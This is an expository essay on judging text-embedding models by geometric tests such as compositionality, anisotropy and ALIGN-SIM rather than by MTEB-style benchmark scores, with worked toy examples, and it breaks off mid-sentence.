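# Evaluating learned representations by their geometric structure instead of benchmark scores

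## What does it mean to evaluate a representation without a task?

In machine learning, a representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers that a model computes for an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. The model, or the part of it, that computes embeddings is called an encoder. Search engines and many other systems compare embeddings instead of raw text or pixels, so their results depend on what the embeddings preserve. Most evaluations test this indirectly, by using the embeddings in applications, called downstream tasks, and measuring how well the applications perform. A smaller body of work tests the embeddings themselves for geometric relations that they should satisfy if they represent meaning in an orderly way. A leading candidate is compositionality, the property that the representation of a whole follows from the representations of its parts and the way they combine.

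### From sentences to vectors

*FLARE* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) represents an encoder as a function z = E(x), where x is a text and z is a list of d numbers. In the eight text encoders the paper compares, d ranges from 384 to 4,096. A typical encoder built on a language model gives each token (a word or a piece of one) its own vector. It then passes these vectors through layers that mix in information from the other tokens, and averages the results, or keeps only the last, to get one vector for the whole text.

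Because of the mixing, a word has no fixed vector inside such a model. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the vectors that three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, gave to the same word in different sentences. On average, one fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variation in these vectors.

Two dimensions are enough to show how the geometry works. Suppose an encoder places four sentences as follows (the coordinates are invented):

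| Sentence | Embedding |
|---|---|
| The dog barked | (3, 3) |
| The dog barked and ran | (4, 3) |
| The dog barked and slept | (3, 4) |
| Interest rates rose | (−3, 4) |

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings* (Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard formula, which divides the sum of the products of matching coordinates by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

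cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

For the two longer dog sentences, the numerator is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24. Each vector has length 5, since 4² + 3² = 25, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For "The dog barked and ran" and "Interest rates rose", the numerator is 4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at right angles. Vectors that point the same way have cosine 1, and opposite vectors have cosine −1. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) changes none of its cosines.

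### Task scores and structural tests

A downstream evaluation starts from a dataset with known answers. *CSRv2* (2026), a paper on very sparse embeddings, describes the protocol of the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), the standard collection of such tasks for text. In a classification task, the evaluator embeds a training set and a test set, fits a logistic regression to the training vectors, and reports its accuracy on the test vectors. *MMTEB* (2025), the multilingual successor, caps the fitting at 100 iterations. The encoder stays frozen. Logistic regression takes a weighted sum of the coordinates and turns it into a probability. It is a readout, a simple function, usually linear, from an embedding to a prediction. In the toy space, a readout that gives the first coordinate a weight of 1, ignores the second, and labels positive totals "about an animal" classifies all four sentences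 correctly. Researchers call a readout a probe when they fit it to find out whether the vectors contain some piece of information, rather than to perform a task.

Other tasks need no readout. In retrieval, the evaluator embeds a query and a collection of documents, ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query, and scores the ranking by how near the top the relevant documents are. The usual score, nDCG@10, is computed over the first ten places. In semantic similarity, the score is the rank correlation between people's ratings of sentence pairs and the cosine similarities of their embeddings. Leaderboards then rank encoders by their average score over many datasets. According to *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026), embedding models have so far been evaluated mainly in this way.

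A structural test starts from a relation. The evaluator states how certain embeddings should stand to one another, then measures how often, or how nearly, they do. Bansal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Set-Theoretic Compositionality of Sentence Embeddings*, offer a clear case. Take two sentences A and B and a third sentence O that expresses only what the two have in common. O contains nothing foreign to A, while B may well do so, and therefore A should be at least as similar to O as it is to B:

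Sim(A, O) − Sim(A, B) ≥ ε

Here ε is a non-negative margin that the evaluator chooses, and the condition must also hold with A and B exchanged. In the toy space, let A and B be the two longer dog sentences and let O be "The dog barked". The cosine between A and O is 21 / (5 × √18), or 0.99, and the cosine between A and B is 0.96. The difference is 0.03, and by symmetry it is the same when A and B are exchanged. The encoder therefore passes if ε is 0.02 and fails if ε is 0.05. The score is the share of thousands of such triples that pass, and computing it requires no classifier or search engine.

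Language processing has an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation, for a similar division. Sparck Jones used them in 1994, in *Towards Better NLP System Evaluation*, to separate a system's own design objectives from its function in an outside setting, and warned that intrinsic evaluation of general-purpose systems was "of limited value". For word embeddings, Schnabel and colleagues distinguished testing directly for relations among words from using the vectors as input to a downstream task.

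### Compositionality as a function

The principle of compositionality comes from the study of language. Philosophers often call it Frege's principle, though Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, credit its first explicit statement to Frege's student Rudolf Carnap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the form that matters for vectors. Let F be a grammatical rule that builds a compound out of the expressions e₁ to eₖ, and let m(e) be the meaning of e. Then for each such rule there must be an operation G on meanings such that

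m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

The meaning of a compound is the result of applying an operation to the meanings of its parts. The operation may depend on the grammatical rule but not on the particular words.

For example, in "Caesar conquered Gaul", the meaning of "Caesar" can be the man, and the meaning of "conquered Gaul" can be the set of people who conquered Gaul. G gives true if the man is in the set and false otherwise, so the sentence is true. If "Cicero" replaces "Caesar", the same G makes the sentence false.

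"Mary kicked the bucket" is a difficult case for the principle. As an idiom, it means that Mary died, which doesn't follow from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket". Worse, the same words in the same order also have a literal meaning, and a function cannot return two values for the same inputs. A defender can reply that "kicked the bucket" is a single vocabulary item made up of three words. The Encyclopedia argues that this reply begs the question unless something other than meaning distinguishes idioms from other phrases.

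Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, carries the definition over to learned vectors. If an input x consists of parts a and b, an encoder f is compositional when

f(x) = f(xₐ) * f(x_b)

where * is some operation that combines two vectors into one. The simplest choice for * is addition. Suppose the toy encoder places "the dog" at (2, 1) and "barked" at (1, 2). Their sum is (3, 3), exactly where "The dog barked" lies. If "and ran" is (1, 0) and "and slept" is (0, 1), the two longer sentences come out right as well.

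Addition ignores word order, a known and very old defect. In *Compositionality I*, Pagin and Westerståhl trace to the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan the view that a compound signifies the sum of what its non-logical terms signify. They object that "All A's are B's" and "All B's are A's" have the same parts and so would have the same sum. An encoder that only added word vectors would likewise put "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" at the same point.

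If any operation is allowed, not just addition, the principle of compositionality becomes trivial. Pagin and Westerståhl point out that if every expression has a different meaning, compositionality in the function form holds automatically. No two compounds share the same part-meanings, so no conflict can arise and G can be a lookup table. Real encoders come close to this situation, since two different texts almost always get vectors that differ in at least one decimal place. Andreas concludes that the evaluator has to commit in advance to a restricted family of operations, a commitment he calls "essentially inevitable". A finding that an encoder is compositional therefore describes how closely its vectors follow a particular rule, such as addition.

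### Anisotropy

Whether a cosine of 0.96 indicates strong similarity depends on the other cosines in the same space. In an anisotropic space, embeddings cluster in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated inputs have high cosine similarity. An isotropic space is one where embeddings are spread evenly over all directions. Ethayarajh measures anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which is 0 in an isotropic space and approaches 1 as the range of directions narrows.

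The toy space turns anisotropic if one adds (20, 20) to every embedding. "The dog barked and ran" moves to (24, 23), "Interest rates rose" to (17, 24), and so on. The distances between the points stay exactly as they were, but the angles seen from the origin shrink:

| Compared with "The dog barked and ran" | Cosine before | Cosine after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| The dog barked | 0.990 | 0.9998 |
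| The dog barked and slept | 0.960 | 0.9991 |
| Interest rates rose | 0.000 | 0.982 |

The order of the three doesn't change, so a search that ranks by cosine would return the same list. A readout with a constant term can subtract the 20 and classify as before. But the difference in the overlap test has fallen from 0.03 to below 0.001, so an encoder that passed at a margin of 0.02 now fails, even though the sentences are still arranged the same way.

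Shifts of this size occur in real models. In GPT-2, Ethayarajh found an average cosine between random words of about 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports cosines for random sentence pairs in four Turkish encoders before any training for similarity search, ranging from 0.78 in the most spread-out encoder to 0.98 in the most crowded. In a space that crowded, a high raw cosine can indicate low similarity. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose vectors in different contexts have an average cosine of 0.95. In an isotropic space, this would mean that the word hardly varies with context. But if two random words average 0.99, it means that the word's own occurrences are less similar to each other than random words are. He corrects for this by subtracting the random-pair average from every measurement.

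Crowding can be defined in ways other than average cosine, and the definitions can disagree. *IsoScore* (2021) argues that average cosine depends heavily on the mean of the data. After the mean is subtracted from every vector, the average random cosine indicates perfect isotropy even if the vectors vary far more in some directions than in others. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, instead uses the share of total variance in the single most variable dimension, and counts an encoder as crowded when that share exceeds 1%. The toy shift would strongly affect Ethayarajh's measure but not Parupudi's, because adding a constant doesn't change any variance. By Parupudi's criterion, nine of nineteen encoders were crowded and ten were well spread. Most of the models fine-tuned for comparing texts were well spread, so anisotropy is mainly a concern for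 language models without that fine-tuning, though E5-Mistral, which had it, was crowded too.

### What "task-agnostic" promises

An evaluation is task-agnostic when it does not depend on performance in a particular application. Such evaluations are useful in the case Jiang and colleagues consider, where a company is choosing an encoder for its own contracts or medical records, nobody has marked which documents answer which queries, and a public benchmark may be a poor guide. Some task-agnostic methods, including theirs, need only unlabelled text, but Bansal and colleagues also needed a sentence expressing the overlap for every pair they tested.

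Meeting that requirement involves choosing data. Bansal and colleagues took runs of three consecutive sentences from news articles and used the language model GPT-3.5 to fuse the first with the second and the second with the third, so that the middle sentence could serve as the overlap of the two fusions. Their scores therefore describe how encoders treat news prose rewritten by GPT-3.5. The encoders might rank differently on poetry or program code.

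The choice of similarity measure can matter just as much. Suppose we test whether "the dog" plus "barked" gives "The dog barked" in the shifted toy space. The parts now lie at (22, 21) and (21, 22) and add up to (43, 43), while the sentence lies at (23, 23). The straight-line distance between the sum and the sentence is about 28, nearly the length of the sentence's vector. Their cosine distance is zero because they lie in the same direction. Both results are valid, but someone who compares embeddings only by angle has reason to prefer cosine because of how they intend to use the vectors.

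Measures that use no task can still assume what good structure is. *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation* (2025) proposes a score named Persistence, which is computed by connecting the points of an embedding cloud at increasing distances and adding up how long separate clusters and loops last before they merge or fill in. The paper treats a larger total as a sign of a better encoder, which is a broad assumption about geometry, although it presents the method as free of assumptions about geometry, tasks or training objectives. Other measures assume that an even spread is better, but Jiang and colleagues object that a random projection can be perfectly uniform and preserve no information. In the extreme case, an encoder that assigned each text a random direction would produce vectors that cover the space evenly but have nothing to do with what the texts mean.

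Researchers also tend to rely on tasks to show that a task-free score is useful. Jiang and colleagues validate theirs by checking how well it reproduces the ranking of encoders on labelled datasets, and the case for Persistence likewise rests on its agreement with supervised performance. This is the right check for an easier-to-run substitute for a benchmark. But it cannot show whether a structural test detects something the benchmark misses, because it counts any disagreement between the two against the test.

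## Why can a high benchmark score leave open how a model represents meaning?

When a benchmark scores an encoder through a linear readout, much of the encoder's geometry has no effect on the score. The reason takes one line of algebra. For an embedding z and readout weights w, the output is w · z. Choose any square matrix M that has an inverse, replace every embedding z by Mz, and replace the weights w by (M⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of M times w. The outputs don't change:

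((M⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Mz) = wᵀM⁻¹Mz = w · z

The angles between embeddings do. Suppose M has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), and apply it to two embeddings at right angles:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| z₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 0.1) |
| Readout weights w | (1, −1) | (1, −20) |
| Output for z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Output for z₂ | −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Cosine between z₁ and z₂ | 0 | 0.995 |

Any accuracy computed from these outputs is the same in both spaces, but the cosine similarity between two inputs that the readout puts in opposite classes rises from about 0 in the first space to nearly 1 in the second.

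The linear change M preserves addition but may not preserve angles. Since M(a + b) = Ma + Mb, a sentence vector that equals the sum of its parts still does after the change. A test for exact additive composition would therefore give the same result in both spaces, while a test based on cosines, such as the overlap condition of Bansal and colleagues, might not.

This argument applies only when the readout is free to adapt. Retrieval and similarity tasks compare representations by cosine, without a fitted readout, so replacing z by Mz would change their scores. Even when a readout is fitted, it may not adapt fully. In the example, the squared length of w rises from 2 to 401, and a procedure that penalises large weights, or stops after 100 iterations as *MMTEB* does, may not reach (1, −20). The algebra therefore shows that representations with very different geometry can give equal predictions,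 but how often training produces them is an empirical question.

### Equal outputs from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far this freedom extends in a network simple enough to solve exactly. The network multiplies an input x by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden vector h, then multiplies h by a matrix W₂ to get the output. Inserting an invertible matrix followed by its inverse between the layers doesn't change the output, as in the toy example. The hidden vectors can also carry variation in the inputs that the task doesn't need, as long as W₂ cancels it. For a task that involved placing items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solve it perfectly while the items' hidden vectors, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between those vectors are unrelated to the hierarchy.

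Other solutions constrain the similarities between hidden vectors much more. Among all the weights that solve the task, those with the smallest sum of squares give hidden vectors that are unique up to rotation and reflection. Neither operation changes a cosine, so the training data alone determine the similarities. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights also pushes a network towards a constrained solution, because it favours small hidden vectors together with small readout weights, and that combination fixes the similarities. In the toy readout, for example, with weights (1, −20), an error of 0.01 in an embedding's second coordinate moves the output by 0.2, whereas with the original weights it would move the output by 0.01. Robustness to noisy inputs doesn't push a network towards constrained solutions, and neither does low error on new data, since a network can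 have the lowest achievable error on a second dataset and still arrange its hidden vectors almost arbitrarily.

They got a similar result in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. This took deliberate optimisation, whereas ordinary training from small initial weights had produced activations that grouped the images by digit. The result therefore shows that such activations are possible, not that they are typical.

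Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models closer to those in everyday use. Given an input x, these models assign each label or next word y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the embedding of the input and g(y) is a vector for the output. Many language models and image classifiers have this form. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, then their embeddings can differ only by an invertible linear map M.

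Trained models never agree exactly, however, and near-agreement guarantees much less. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose embeddings form the same clusters in a different arrangement, then lengthen the output vectors g(y). As the length goes from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, falls from 0.89 to 0.0001. Yet the correlation between the two sets of embeddings, calculated to ignore any linear map between them, stays at or below 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect match. Long output vectors make every prediction nearly certain, so the tiny probabilities of the remaining labels barely affect the divergence, even though the clusters' relative positions depend on those probabilities.

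Something similar happened in ordinary training. Two image classifiers that differed only in their training run reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The correlation between their embeddings was 0.55. This pair is weaker evidence than the construction because the embeddings had only two dimensions, which crowds ten classes together, and because the models' predictions differed despite their similar losses, with a divergence of about 1.1. In a further experiment on synthetic data, networks became more alike in both predictions and representations as their width grew from 16 to 256 units, so large encoders may differ less than these examples suggest.

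### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to inspect completely. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent, the standard method, and the two pictures look identical.

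Each hidden neuron also responds to every pixel, so its activity can be shown as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures are symmetric from the early layers on, and distinct neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, they are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth without disrupting the rest of the face, while changing one in the trained network distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation, in which the network encodes the same regularity separately in several places and mixes together things that should vary independently. They call the opposite ideal a unified factored representation.

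Kumar and colleagues consider an objection suggested by the matrix M, that the patchwork may be the same tidy structure in rotated coordinates. They examined the activations along their main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained. A larger uncertainty is whether the finding extends from these networks to large models. The detailed evidence comes from three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple). For language models, they rely on analogy and on behavioural hints, such as that GPT-3's addition depended on what kind of objects it was adding.

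A separate group has since tested whether gradient descent must end in a patchwork. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more symmetric, more readable features. They scored networks by the share of weights that one can disturb while an AI judge still recognises the object. Three standard pruning methods, allowed the same number of weights, scored zero. The benefit also depended on depth, peaking at a particular number of layers for each picture. The score reflects robustness at least as much as composition, so it is only a rough guide. Still, the result suggests that gradient descent can find orderly solutions, though seldom without help.

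*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, tests a direct way to make a network's hidden activations more regular. The group trained a second network to compress the first one's hidden activations and penalised the first for activations that compressed badly. A butterfly network trained this way produced nearly the same picture with more regular hidden patterns. The group then applied the method to a small language-model-style network learning division modulo 97. Such networks fit their training examples early but start to solve unseen ones only much later. With this penalty added to a standard penalty on large weights, the median network reached that point in about one-twelfth as many training steps. An ordinary held-out test detects this difference, so the experiment bears on the value of regular representations, not on whether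 scores can miss them.

### What the leaderboard adds

Averaging scores on public leaderboards also creates practical problems. The largest leaderboard for embeddings, MTEB, now covers text and images in more than 1,000 languages, and *MVEB* (2026) extends it to video. A single average combines accuracies, rank correlations and, for clustering, a measure of agreement with reference groups. *MMTEB* drops tasks whose results closely track those of others, so that near-duplicates don't count twice, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each remaining task and language.

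That decision can change the winner. El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *HUME*, scored 13 embedding models and a few human annotators on 16 MTEB datasets, which make 26 combinations of dataset and language. Sixteen of these are in English. Splitting their published figures by language gives the following averages:

| | English (16) | Other languages (10) | All 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper, the top model overall | 89 | 67 | 80.1 |
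| E5-Mistral | 84 | 69 | 78.2 |
| Human annotators | 77 | 79 | 77.6 |

Jasper leads E5-Mistral overall because most of the tests are in English. On the non-English tests, E5-Mistral scores higher, and the human annotators do better than every model. The gap within a single model is even wider. Jasper scores 83 on clustering English texts but 44 on Russian ones, so its overall score of 80.1 is a poor guide to how well it groups Russian documents.

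Another difficulty is that models train on the benchmark's own material. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, report that the highest-ranking models on the older English leaderboard got there by training on benchmark tasks, usually on the training portions of datasets whose test portions MTEB uses. They introduced a zero-shot score,

z = 1 − n_train / n_total

where n_train is the number of benchmark datasets that the model trained on and n_total is the number in the benchmark. A model that trained on 2 out of 40 would score 0.95. The maintainers at first showed only models with a score of 1 or with unknown training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had been honest and spared those who disclosed nothing, and the maintainers dropped the filter.

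It is unclear how much the overlap distorts rankings. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared an ordinary leaderboard with one that controls for leaked questions by paraphrasing them. The rank correlation across 47 public models was 0.997, because leakage had raised all the scores by similar amounts. But those were general language models. Rankings do shift when contamination is uneven, according to the same paper, and zero-shot scores vary widely among embedding models. The direct evidence on embeddings is mildly reassuring. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) altered the test texts and measured how far scores fell. On English data, models with known training overlap lost about half a point less, on average, than models without it. They would probably have lost more if they had only memorised the test style. However,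 the overlap records cover only what developers disclosed.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator runs the model. Some encoders expect a short prefix that marks a text as a query or a passage, and the BGE family scored far below its reported level until MTEB supported these prefixes. According to *MVEB*, MTEB now stores the full settings with every result. This makes scores reproducible, but it doesn't correct errors in a benchmark's reference answers.

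### What the human baseline found about the labels

El Assadi and colleagues tried to establish what counts as a good score, and found no clear answer for some datasets. Their human annotators placed fourth among the 13 models. The annotators' weakest classification result was on labelling short texts by emotion, where they matched the official label 45.8% of the time. Their agreement with each other was only 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It's hard to see which single emotion would be correct for one of the items, "I am feeling very indecisive and spontaneous". On grouping scientific papers by field, two annotators agreed no better than chance. They scored 49.2 against the official categories, while models reached 84.6. A paper on learning from sound and video together could reasonably go under vision, audio or machine learning.

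El Assadi and colleagues conclude that models probably score high on such data by consistently reproducing labelling habits, not through better understanding. They recommend replacing both datasets, along with a Russian similarity dataset that contains parsing errors. Their conclusion is plausible for the emotion labels, where a readout can learn the habits from training examples. It is less certain for clustering, which isn't fitted to the official categories. If a model recovers those categories, either they appeared in its training data or it found a real pattern in the texts that two hurried readers missed, and the study can't establish which.

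Models also outscore people on tasks where annotators agree well, such as reordering search results by relevance, where the best model beat them in English by 96.4 to 87.2. The human scores are rough because each task used only 20 to 50 items, with two annotators for English and one for other languages, all co-authors of the paper. The scores are accurate enough to identify a broken dataset, but a gap of 2.5 points between people and the best model means little.

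### Structure that the test set leaves out

Even with perfect labels, a test measures only the distinctions that its items require. The best-known example is models such as CLIP, which embed pictures and captions in one space. By 2022 these models did well on retrieval, the task of finding the right caption for a picture among thousands. Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, shuffled the words of the captions and found that retrieval often suffered only slightly. Few captions in the standard test sets use the same words in a different order, so knowing which words occur is nearly enough to pick the right one. When they asked models to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", several did little better than chance, a weakness that years of retrieval scores had not revealed.

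Weller and colleagues describe a different omission in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). If an encoder gives each text a single vector, the number of dimensions limits which combinations of documents any query can rank at the top. In two dimensions, for example, if four documents lie on a circle, pointing north, east, south and west, the two closest in angle to any query are always neighbours, so north and south can never be the top two. However the documents are arranged around the circle, only four of the six possible pairs can be the top two.

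Ordinary retrieval benchmarks don't expose this because they test only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Weller and colleagues built the LIMIT dataset to test very many of them. Its documents list things that people like, and each query asks who likes a certain thing and has two correct answers. The language is simple, yet leading encoders with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions found fewer than a fifth of the correct documents in their first hundred results. They struggled even on a version with only 46 documents. Training on similar data barely helped, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the problem.

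The geometric limit can't fully explain the failures on 46 documents, because in exact arithmetic four dimensions are enough for any pair of documents to be ranked first by some query. Suppose each document has its own angle t and the vector (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t). For any two documents at angles a and b, there is a query whose score equals a constant minus (1 − cos(t − a))(1 − cos(t − b)). That product is zero at a and b and positive everywhere else, so those two documents come first. With many documents, the differences between scores become tiny, and nothing in normal training leads an encoder to such an arrangement. The failures therefore reflect how trained encoders use the dimensions they have. The geometric limit matters when queries have many correct answers or the vectors have few dimensions.

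### When the task score is enough

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that people use encoders to get something done, so if no task reveals a difference between two encoders, the difference may not matter. For a fixed use, they are right. A company that sorts support messages with a frozen encoder and a fitted readout would get identical results from both versions of the toy space, so it has no reason to care that the cosine is 0 in one and 0.995 in the other. This would hold for new messages too, because the two systems give the same output for every possible input, however differently they work inside.

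A benchmark shows only that two encoders score alike on the inputs it contains. The caption models had high scores, and their weakness appeared as soon as word order mattered. The caption-swapping test is itself a task, and some structural tests could also be called small benchmarks, so it is reasonable to answer a poor benchmark with a better one. But someone has to suspect a weakness before writing a task for it. These cases don't settle whether orderly geometry predicts success on new combinations of familiar parts.

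The reply also fails when the encoder is used for a different task. Suppose the company later uses its vectors to search for similar messages. In the altered toy space, z₁ and z₂ belong to opposite classes but are nearly identical, so a search for one returns the other. Fitting a new readout would be safer than comparing the vectors directly, since a readout can undo M, but it may need large weights and enough examples to learn them.

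Further training is another kind of reuse. Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the skull paper, tested it on networks with matching outputs in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their simplest case is the function y = |x|. One network, built by hand, computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so both halves of the curve come from one symmetric design. Others learned the same curve from examples. Lehman and Stanley then trained each network on positive x only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps 20 times, and checked how the output for negative x had changed. The hand-built network kept the original curve much better. The bred skull network likewise kept the rest of its face through 30 rounds of training on the mouth region, while the conventionally trained copy deteriorated.

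Most of the new skull targets came from varying the bred network's own weights, which might have favoured it. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw new ones, and the bred network kept its advantage, though not equally for every target. The advantage disappeared when the new material didn't fit the network's structure. All the networks degraded badly after training towards a skull with an X painted on one side. The hand-built network forgot more than the ones that had learned from examples when the new curve was a saw-tooth with no symmetry.

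## What is the argument for simple structural criteria?

Supporters of structural criteria mostly argue from uses that a leaderboard doesn't cover. Bansal and colleagues, for example, want embeddings that people can interpret. In ordinary coordinate geometry, a point between two others resembles both, so they think it natural to expect the vector for what two sentences share to lie between the vectors for the two sentences. The proportion of cases that meet such expectations would measure an encoder's interpretability, and a user choosing among encoders with similar accuracy could pick the one with the highest proportion.

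This is a sensible tie-break because it gives up little accuracy. Calling the number "interpretability" is harder to justify, because Bansal and colleagues measured how the vectors are arranged but didn't test whether people can better predict the behaviour of a high-scoring encoder.

### What a failed test can reveal

A low average score over dozens of tasks can have many causes, and a fitted readout adds another, because the readout itself may be responsible for a good or bad score. A structural test can change one thing at a time. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) insert a single word at a random place in a sentence, either an article, which shouldn't change the meaning, or "not", which should. Both edits add one word, so the amount of added text can't explain a difference between their effects. They then plot how similar each kind of variant is to the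 original and compute the area that the two curves share, from 0 (fully separate) to 1 (identical).

On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the Dutch model GroNLP placed variants with an added article close to the originals and negated variants further away. The curves for the two kinds of variant overlapped by an area of only 0.02. FastText, an older model, had the specific fault of reversing this order, so adding an article moved the vector more than adding "not" did. A small overlap is therefore not enough on its own, because two curves can be well separated in the wrong order.

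The cause of a failure can still be unclear. For some sentences, inserting one word led MPNet, a popular sentence encoder, to produce a vector whose cosine with the original sentence's vector was near −1. Keuren and colleagues conclude that the model reacts strongly to shifts in word position. But a cosine of −1 means that the vectors point in opposite directions, so the edited sentence would be less similar to the original than an unrelated sentence normally is. A fault in the experimental setup could also produce this result.

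### Embeddings as measuring instruments

Social scientists use embeddings to measure things like stereotypes or the cultural meaning of class. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, argues that such measurement depends more on stable, readable geometry than on predictive power. Researchers commonly build a direction from word lists. To measure size, for instance, they average the vectors of words like "large", subtract the average for words like "small", and score any other word by how far it lies along the resulting direction.

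The matrix M from the previous section, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1), shows what can go wrong. Suppose the "large" words average (1, 0) and the "small" words average (−1, 0), so that a word's score is its first coordinate. M leaves both averages where they are but moves other words:

| | Vector before | Size score | Vector after | Size score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (−0.8, 1) | −0.8 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.2 |
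| whale | (0.9, −1) | 0.9 | (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.1 |

After the change, the mouse gets a higher size score than the whale. A readout with weights (1, −10) would recover the original scores exactly, so a benchmark that fits a readout could rate the two spaces equally. But fitting that readout requires examples whose sizes are known, and the method was meant to work without them.

Plisiecki proposes four requirements for an embedding space that serves as an instrument, each with a possible measure:

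- Distances and directions should be legible, which one could check by seeing whether cosines stay stable when the encoder learns from different samples of a corpus.
- Directions should lead back to language. People who don't know what a direction represents should agree on what its nearest words have in common.
- Similarity should follow meaning and not punctuation or word frequency. The proposed measure compares the similarity of texts that differ only in form with that of texts that look alike but differ in meaning.
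- The space should fit human categories, for example by matching people's ratings of typical members best at the level of "chair", as opposed to "furniture" or "kitchen chair".

For many measurements, these standards lead Plisiecki to prefer older encoders with one fixed vector per word, even though they merge a word's different senses. Newer models separate the senses but mix meaning with syntax, capitalisation and position, and a researcher must also choose a layer. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown how much a study would gain from a more readable space.

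### ALIGN-SIM

*ALIGN-SIM* (Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) turned intuitions about meaning into five tests. In the table, S is the original sentence, P is a paraphrase, and ε is a margin.

| Criterion | Comparison | What the encoder should do |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distinction | A paraphrase pair and a random pair R₁, R₂ | Sim(S, P) − Sim(R₁, R₂) > ε |
| Synonym replacement | S with one to three words replaced by synonyms | Keep the similarity high |
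| Antonym replacement | A, which is S with one word replaced by its antonym | Sim(S, P) − Sim(S, A) > ε |
| Paraphrase without negation | A negative sentence and an affirmative rewording | Keep the similarity high |
| Jumbling | J, which is S with one to three pairs of words swapped | Sim(S, P) − Sim(S, J) > ε |

For example, replacing "dispatched" with "deployed" in a sentence about FBI agents should barely move the sentence's vector, while replacing "fewer than a dozen" with "more than a dozen" should move it further than a paraphrase would. The sentences came mainly from Quora questions, Wikipedia and news articles.

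Mahajan and colleagues tested 13 encoders, five built to embed sentences and eight based on large language models. They also scored each one on SentEval, an older benchmark, by fitting a logistic regression on seven classification tasks. No encoder met all five criteria, although most did well on SentEval, and Mahajan and colleagues concluded that popular benchmarks miss something important. In the antonym test, nearly every encoder placed the sentence with the opposite word closer to the original than it placed the paraphrase, though LLaMA-2 was a partial exception. The language models did better on the jumbling test, perhaps because predicting the next word teaches a model to attend to word order. The sentence encoders SBERT and USE led on the other three criteria.

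Some of these results are hard to interpret because an antonym swap changes one word, whereas a paraphrase may change nearly all of them. Frias (2026) found in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that comparing one-word reversals with full rewordings confounds meaning with word overlap, and can make a fairly good encoder appear to get meaning backwards. Word overlap probably isn't the whole explanation here, since most encoders also failed on the Wikipedia pairs, whose paraphrases share most of their words with the originals.

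The synonym scores have a different problem. To stop crowded encoders from scoring well merely because all their cosines are high, Mahajan and colleagues multiplied each average cosine by

α = 1 − r

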